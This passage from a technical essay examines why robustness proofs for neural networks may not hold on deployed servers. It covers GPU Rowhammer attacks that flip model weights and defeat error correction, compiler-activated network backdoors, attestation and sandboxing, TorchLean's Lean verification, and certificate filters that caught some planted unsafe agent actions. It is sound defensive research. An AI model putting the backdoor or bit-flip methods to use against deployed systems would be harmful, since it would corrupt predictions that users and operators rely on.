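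Integer weights limit how much one flipped bit can change the score. If an 8-bit format covers the range from −1 to 1, flipping the highest bit moves a weight by about 1, and the score in this example by about 0.1. That could still change a close decision, but an engineer could plausibly subtract that change from the margin in advance.

### What error-correcting memory can and can't catch

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. For example, suppose a very small code stores 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111. If the memory later reads 0001, the nearest valid word is 0000, so it corrects the last bit. If it reads 0011, both valid words are equally close, so it can only report an error. But if three bits of 0000 flip and it reads 0111, the nearest valid word is 1111, so it changes the one remaining correct bit.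 The program then receives a wrong value without any warning of an uncorrectable error.

Error correction would have stopped GPUHammer, because the attack never flipped more than one bit in any memory row. NVIDIA recommended switching it on as the main defence, but it is usually off by default. On the A6000, error correction uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

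A stronger attack, described in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), then defeated it. On four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off, the attack caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The rate on the A6000 was about 114,000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The half-precision weights of a ResNet-50 take up about 51 MB. If the flips were evenly spread, that much memory would contain fewer than one vulnerable bit at the old rate and almost 6,000 at the new one, giving an attacker who wanted to change particular weights many more bits to choose from.

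More flips also make it more likely that two or three fall into the same protected block. With error correction on, the researchers searched four banks of the A6000 and caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct. They also caused one triple flip, which the card reported as corrected although the data were wrong. Judging by the errors, they infer that NVIDIA uses eight check bits for every 16 bytes of data. (Correcting every single flip and detecting every double flip in 16 bytes requires nine check bits, so the undisclosed scheme must differ somewhat from this description.)

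A detected error is better than a wrong answer, but it stops every program on these GPUs and forces a reset. The attack caused about one such error per hour. If each reset takes 18 minutes, the GPU is unavailable nearly a quarter of the time.

Detection can also come too late, because programs could keep using the damaged data for up to 10 milliseconds after a double flip before the driver stopped them. In the GPUThor experiments, Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to gain full control of the host computer. They damaged the tables that determine which memory a GPU program may access, not the weights of a model. The version based on detected errors worked only with the host's IOMMU off, the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. The version based on the silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, but it depended on the only such error they found in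 four banks.

NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, passed on NVIDIA's main recommendations, which are to combine error correction with IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and use data-centre products where operators need more assurance. According to the notice, IOMMU isolation can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. I think "limit" is the safer reading, given the result with the silent error.

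The researchers found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested or on those with other types of memory, including HBM, which server GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use. They could test error correction only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards didn't let them switch it on. Nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack on a certified model.

### Why a proof about the model can't rule this out

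A robustness proof assumes that the server runs the verified weights $\theta$ in the stated environment $E$. The flaws above make that assumption false, so the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the server.

A stronger theorem could allow for some changes to the weights. Let $\Theta$ contain every version of the weights with at most one flipped bit. A verifier could try to prove that

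$$\arg\max_i r(x';\theta',E)_i=c\quad\text{for every } \theta'\in\Theta \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon .$$

This might succeed for integer weights on inputs with large margins. It would usually fail for half-precision weights, because flipping a single exponent bit can change the output by more than any margin, so refusing the certificate would be correct.

Even a successful proof would cover only the weights. The same memory holds the program's instructions, the scores and the final answer, and a bit flip can hit any of them. An attacker who can run code on the server could also tamper with the random number generator, swap the decoder or install a malicious compiler, but it is easier to overwrite the result after the network has chosen a class. No property of $f$ or $r$ can prevent that, because the network has already finished. If the certifier runs on the same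 computer, the attacker can forge its output as well.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A robustness proof applies only to the weights that were certified, and security measures can help ensure that the server loads those weights. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. An engineer can record the hash of the weights when certifying them and configure the server not to start if its copy has a different hash.

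Docker identifies each layer of a container image by its hash, but those hashes may not cover the model's weights. Jebari and colleagues found projects that had removed the weights from their container images so that they could update the model without rebuilding the image, and they recommend doing so because it saves time and space. Weights stored outside the image need their own hash, as do the libraries that the host inserts and any GPU code compiled at start-up.

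A file can match its recorded hash and still be unsafe, because a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since certification. The backdoored networks by Chen and colleagues would match their recorded hashes, because the official compiler activates the backdoor without changing the published weights. The flawed copies of libwebp would match too.

A digital signature also identifies who approved the file. A certifier could sign one statement that contains the hash of the weights, the norm, the certified radius and the environment. A customer could then check that the certificate belongs to the network on offer and not to a safer one that the supplier verified instead. The customer still could not tell from the signature which network the supplier's server runs.

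Remote attestation lets a customer check what software a server has started before sending it any data. Protected hardware in the server records the hashes of the software as it starts, and signs the list with a key that the operator can't extract. The customer then compares the list with the expected values. If the list includes the kernel and the GPU driver, attestation covers parts of the system that a container image leaves to the host.

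However, this kind of attestation describes the software only as it was at startup. The list doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in a correctly recorded library, or if a bit flips in the weights. To catch a flipped bit, the server has to recheck the weights while it is running. Hashing the 51 MB of weights in a ResNet-50 every few seconds takes little compute, but answers given between the flip and the next check could still be wrong. Someone who has taken over the host could also disable the check.

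Keeping other customers off the GPU prevents some of these attacks. Lin and colleagues note in the GPUHammer study that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode assigns a whole GPU to one protected virtual machine. Their attack requires placing a victim's weights next to the attacker's own memory, which an attacker can't do without sharing the GPU.

### Isolating the decoder

Sandboxing limits what a program can do after an attacker takes it over, and is particularly useful for the decoder, which processes files from strangers. The decoder could run in a separate process that can't use the network or open other files, and can only return an array of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who exploits a flaw like the one in libwebp could still make it return any picture.

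That gains the attacker little, because an attacker who chooses the file could have sent an ordinary one containing the same picture. The certifier examines the pixels that the network receives, so its certificate holds for those pixels. The main remaining danger is that a person who opens the file with a repaired decoder sees a different picture from the one the network received, as in the image-scaling attacks.

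This argument works only if the system starts a new process for every file. If the same process then decodes the next customer's picture, the attacker can change that one too. The network would then classify a picture that the customer never sent, and the certifier might correctly certify it.

The sandbox can also have flaws. An ordinary container is a weak sandbox because it shares the host's kernel, and the flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit allowed attackers to escape while the container was starting. A decoder doesn't need the GPU, so an operator can run it without that toolkit. A virtual machine isolates the decoder further because it has its own kernel, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

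## Putting the model, its arithmetic and the checker under one definition

Remote attestation can confirm that a server has loaded the certified weights, but the network's function also depends on the operations that connect them. The verifier usually reads these operations from a converted file, while the server may run the original program. If it does, and the conversion changed the function, the proof is about a different network from the one deployed. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by defining the network, its arithmetic and the certificate checker all in Lean, a language that can both run programs and check proofs about them.

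### From PyTorch to the verifier

Engineers usually write and train a network in PyTorch. An export program converts it to an ONNX file, and the verifier reads that file and builds its own version of the network. Many exporters run the model once on an example input and record the operations. If a model sharpens dark images and leaves bright ones alone, a recording made with a bright image omits the sharpening step.

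The meaning of an operation can also change on the way:

- ONNX has numbered versions of its operator set, and each file states which version it uses. A tool that assumes another version may compute something else.
- Padding adds zeros at the edge of the data so that a layer's windows fit. Suppose a layer sums windows of three numbers, moving two places at a time, over the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. It needs one extra zero. With the zero at the end, the sums are 6 and 7. With the zero at the start, they are 3 and 9.
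- Layout is the order in which a program stores an array. An image with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 by rows but 1, 3, 2, 4 by columns, so the next layer may apply its weights to the wrong pixels.
- An attention mask stops a language model from using later tokens when it processes an earlier one. Without the mask, text that should come later can affect the result.
- Batch normalisation, a common kind of layer, subtracts an average from each value and rescales the result. In training mode it uses the average of the current batch, and in evaluation mode a stored one. With a stored average of 3 and a batch average of 5, an activation of 5 becomes 2 in evaluation mode and 0 in training mode, before rescaling.

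Any of these errors can occur without crashing the program, because the output can still have the right shape. A verifier may then prove a true statement about a computation that uses the wrong padding or mask.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the verified file and the running program the implementation gap. The paper points out that ONNX has no formal definition that could settle a disagreement between two tools. In September 2024, the ONNX documentation described convolution in one sentence: the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For other details, it referred readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. VNN-LIB, the usual format for the property to be proved, has no formal definition either. Stating robustness for a single image takes a couple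 of thousand lines in this format, so a mistake is easy to miss.

### One graph with several readings

TorchLean turns a network into a graph whose nodes are basic operations such as convolution or ReLU. Each operation has one definition in Lean, including details such as padding, and Lean rejects a program whose array shapes don't fit together. The definitions don't specify the type of number, so the same graph can be interpreted using real numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals.

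For example, take a graph that adds $2^{24}$ to its input and then subtracts $2^{24}$ again. For an input of 1, the readings are:

| Reading | After the addition | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 16,777,217 | 1 |
| Single precision | 16,777,216 | 0 |
| Intervals, rounded outwards to single precision | [16,777,216, 16,777,218] | [0, 2] |

Szász and colleagues used this sum to detect a machine's precision. In TorchLean, a theorem has to state which interpretation of the arithmetic it covers, so a reader can see whether that interpretation matches the machine.

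For the single-precision reading, George and colleagues wrote a Lean model of the number format that reproduces it bit by bit, including infinities and invalid results. They also have a simpler model that computes each operation exactly and then rounds, which is easier to use in proofs about accumulated error. They proved that the two models agree on the basic operations as long as no result overflows or becomes invalid.

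### Checking bounds from an outside program

The strongest verifiers are large programs, and proving them correct would be very difficult. George and colleagues instead let an outside program search for a proof and check its result in Lean. For a graph $G$, a property $\Phi$ and a certificate $C$, they aim for theorems of the form

$$\operatorname{check}(G,\Phi,C)=\text{true}\;\Longrightarrow\;\Phi([\![G]\!]),$$

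where $[\![G]\!]$ is the function that the graph computes under the chosen reading. The outside program can contain any number of bugs. If its certificate is wrong, a correct checker rejects it.

Suppose a neuron computes $2a-b$, and the checker has already established that $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1. The checker then calculates that the neuron's value lies in [−1, 2]. It accepts a claimed range of [−1.5, 2.5], which is looser but still true, and rejects a claimed range of [−0.5, 2].

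With intervals alone, the outside program doesn't help, because the checker repeats its whole calculation. With linear bounds, it can save the checker a long search. If a ReLU's input $z$ can be positive or negative, the line $\alpha z$ never exceeds the ReLU's output for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, and the outside program may have to search for a long time to find good slopes for thousands of neurons. Given those slopes, the checker can calculate the bounds in a single pass. If the outside program has split the problem into cases, the checker also has to confirm that the cases cover the whole ball.

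### What Lean has proved and what it has only run

As of May 2026, the parts of TorchLean had the following status:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds contain the graph's true values | Proved for a supported set of operations |
| Linear bounds | Proved for some operations |
| Translation of a TorchLean program into a graph | Proved for simple programs that only run forwards |
| Backpropagation computes the correct derivative | Proved in real arithmetic, for supported operations |
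| Certificates from outside programs | Checked by a program written in Lean |
| Conversion of ONNX files | Done by a Python script, without a proof |
| GPU routines | Tested or assumed |
| Real processors match the single-precision model | Assumed |

The examples are small. One is a linear classifier with 650 parameters for 8-by-8 images of digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 at an L-infinity radius of 0.02, averaging 0.032 milliseconds per image. α,β-CROWN can handle far larger networks, but without a machine-checked proof.

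A harder test used 30 questions about MNIST networks in the style of the verification competition. In Lean, interval bounds settled none of them and linear bounds settled 6. An outside program with optimised slopes found bounds strong enough to settle 13, but those bounds count as checked only after Lean recalculates them.

George and colleagues describe the 6 answers as "Lean-verified", but the answers still depend on unproved arithmetic and an unproved conversion, the two problems that TorchLean is meant to solve. A program written in Lean recalculated the bounds using Lean's fast floating-point numbers. Ordinary compiled code carries out that arithmetic, so Lean's core, the small program that checks proofs, can't verify the results. The network also came from an ONNX file that the Python script had converted. A network written directly in TorchLean avoids the conversion.

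Using the bit-by-bit model instead is extremely slow. In an experiment with a small neural controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with this model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

TorchLean can also run larger kinds of model, including language models and image generators, partly on a GPU. These examples don't include proofs about the complete models.

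### What remains in the trusted base

The trusted base of a theorem in Lean includes Lean's core and the definitions the theorem uses. If the definition of convolution uses the wrong padding, Lean will accept a correct proof about the wrong operation. For a claim about a deployed network, the trusted base also includes everything between the graph and the running program.

On a GPU, a large amount of code goes unchecked. Lean calls routines written in other languages, and its core checks neither those routines nor NVIDIA's libraries. George and colleagues propose a written contract for each routine, specifying that its result agrees with the Lean definition, exactly or within a stated tolerance, for a particular number format, memory layout and order of addition. Engineers can test whether a routine meets its contract, and batch-invariant kernels would make the tests more informative because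 the result wouldn't change with the server's load. But the tests would miss Chen and colleagues' compiler backdoors, which exploit differences within a normal tolerance.

A proof in Lean may cover little of the code that runs. For example, FlashAttention is a fast way to compute attention on a GPU, which saves time by dividing the calculation into blocks. George and colleagues can prove that their FlashAttention operator is the same function as ordinary attention, but their definition deliberately ignores the block sizes, so the theorem can't reveal a mistake in how the GPU program divides the work.

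Every project described so far has a similar limit. Murray's Rocq proofs, for example, cover the theory of his certifier but not its Python code. An advantage of TorchLean is that a theorem about a real processor has to list its assumption about the processor as a condition, so users can see that the assumption is unproved.

### A wider agenda for verification languages

TorchLean is close to one of the solutions that Cordeiro and colleagues proposed a year earlier, a single language for the network, its training and the properties to be proved. They compared existing tools on five features: a precise definition of what is proved, handling of the implementation gap, support for preprocessing, proofs that another program can check, and training aimed at the property. No tool had all five, and α,β-CROWN had none. Their other proposal, formal interfaces, would leave the implementation gap open.

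They also describe an embedding gap between the things a user cares about and the numbers a network receives. Suppose a network receives "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A verifier usually checks every value from 0 to 1, including values such as 0.97 that match neither answer, so it may report a failure that can never happen. Closing the gap requires a proof that a property of the network implies the desired property of the whole system, including steps such as resizing. The earlier resizing bound is one such proof. It turns a certified radius at the network's input into one for the full-size image. Cordeiro and colleagues want a compiler to handle such translations automatically.

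### Certificates for the steps around a language model

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean for systems built around language models. Its certificates cover calculations that take the model's output as given, and leave the model itself unverified.

Suppose a medical assistant recommends a drug. One program splits the recommendation into separate claims, and another judges whether the retrieved documents support or contradict each of them. Lean can then prove that the total weight of the contradicted claims is below a limit. If the second program overlooks a contradiction, the proof is still valid, but the recommendation may be dangerous. Koomullil acknowledges this and lists five remaining assumptions of this type, including that the programs split the recommendation and judge the claims correctly.

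These certificates are much weaker than a robustness certificate, which covers every input in a ball. The one in this example covers one addition for one answer. Another of Koomullil's certificates bounds how far a model's numerical representation of a text moves when somebody rewords the text, but only for a finite list of rewordings.

The certificates can still be useful as filters. In one test, the system caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% to catch them all. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses for this test in earlier rounds, so an independent replication would be valuable.

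Another test checked an AI agent's actions against written conditions before allowing them. This stopped 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but fell short of the 95% target. The rest got through because the conditions didn't cover them, not because a proof had failed.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Engineers have more experience with this problem in conventional software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. The rules for doing this, called a protocol, are notoriously hard to implement.

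| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 | |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | A check compared a value with itself in effect, so it always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported every program as verified |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but most of the bugs they found came from false assumptions about neighbouring software. Chapar's servers, for example, sent updates over a network service that can lose or duplicate messages, while its proof assumed a reliable network. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to catch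 up. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

The specification bugs are harder to notice because the program may work correctly. IronFleet contained code to stop a server from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the modified program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification didn't require the protection, so users couldn't rely on the proof to rule out duplicates. The developers didn't consider this a bug because, in their view, the application could remove duplicates itself.

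Robustness is a weak specification too, since a network that gives every image the same class satisfies it perfectly.

The faulty tool in the table, which belonged to IronFleet, shipped with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed immediately. Another program read the first line of the output, which listed no errors, and stopped before the line that reported the crash. It would have accepted even a program offered as proof of a false statement.

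Tests can find many such faults. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that duplicate network messages, interrupt disk writes and run the verifier on programs it should reject. These tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The team also removes parts of a program at random to see whether the proof still succeeds, which would suggest that the specification is too weak. Szász and colleagues built networks with environment triggers, which can test neural network verifiers in a similar way because a practically sound verifier should reject them.

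### How much the unproved part matters

Supporters of verification can point to the zero in the table, since all four unverified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined for comparison had reported protocol bugs within a single year. A verified component can violate its specification only if its code has a bug and the verification also has a bug that hides it. Developers must also state their assumptions about the network or the disk to write the proof, and other people can then test them.

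Critics can use the same study, because only 12 of the 555 reported bugs sampled from the four unverified systems were in the protocols. Most were in storage (230) and management tools (160), which the verified systems largely lacked. Proving the protocol correct would therefore have prevented about 2% of the reported bugs, although a protocol bug can be especially damaging. Responding to the study in the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that a fair comparison would test whether proof or other methods produce more reliable software with the same resources, a question the study can't answer.

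The bugs were also concentrated in the connecting code, specifications and helper tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines, compared with 20,000 to 54,000 for each whole system. This pattern is partly because the researchers excluded operating systems, hardware and the core of the verifier. But it is encouraging for conventional software, because developers can test a few hundred lines thoroughly.

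Much more of a machine-learning system is unproved, including the compiler, driver and numerical libraries that a network on a GPU depends on. None of the three verified distributed systems ran several threads at once, while a GPU runs thousands. These differences and TorchLean's 80,000-fold slowdown make a proof of the entire stack unrealistic for current large models.

Partial proofs are still useful, but this affects which part to prove next. The script that converts ONNX files for TorchLean is a better candidate than a GPU library, because it is small and a mistake in it can make every later proof irrelevant. Proving it correct would require a precise definition of ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues report that a working group has started to write one for safety-related systems.
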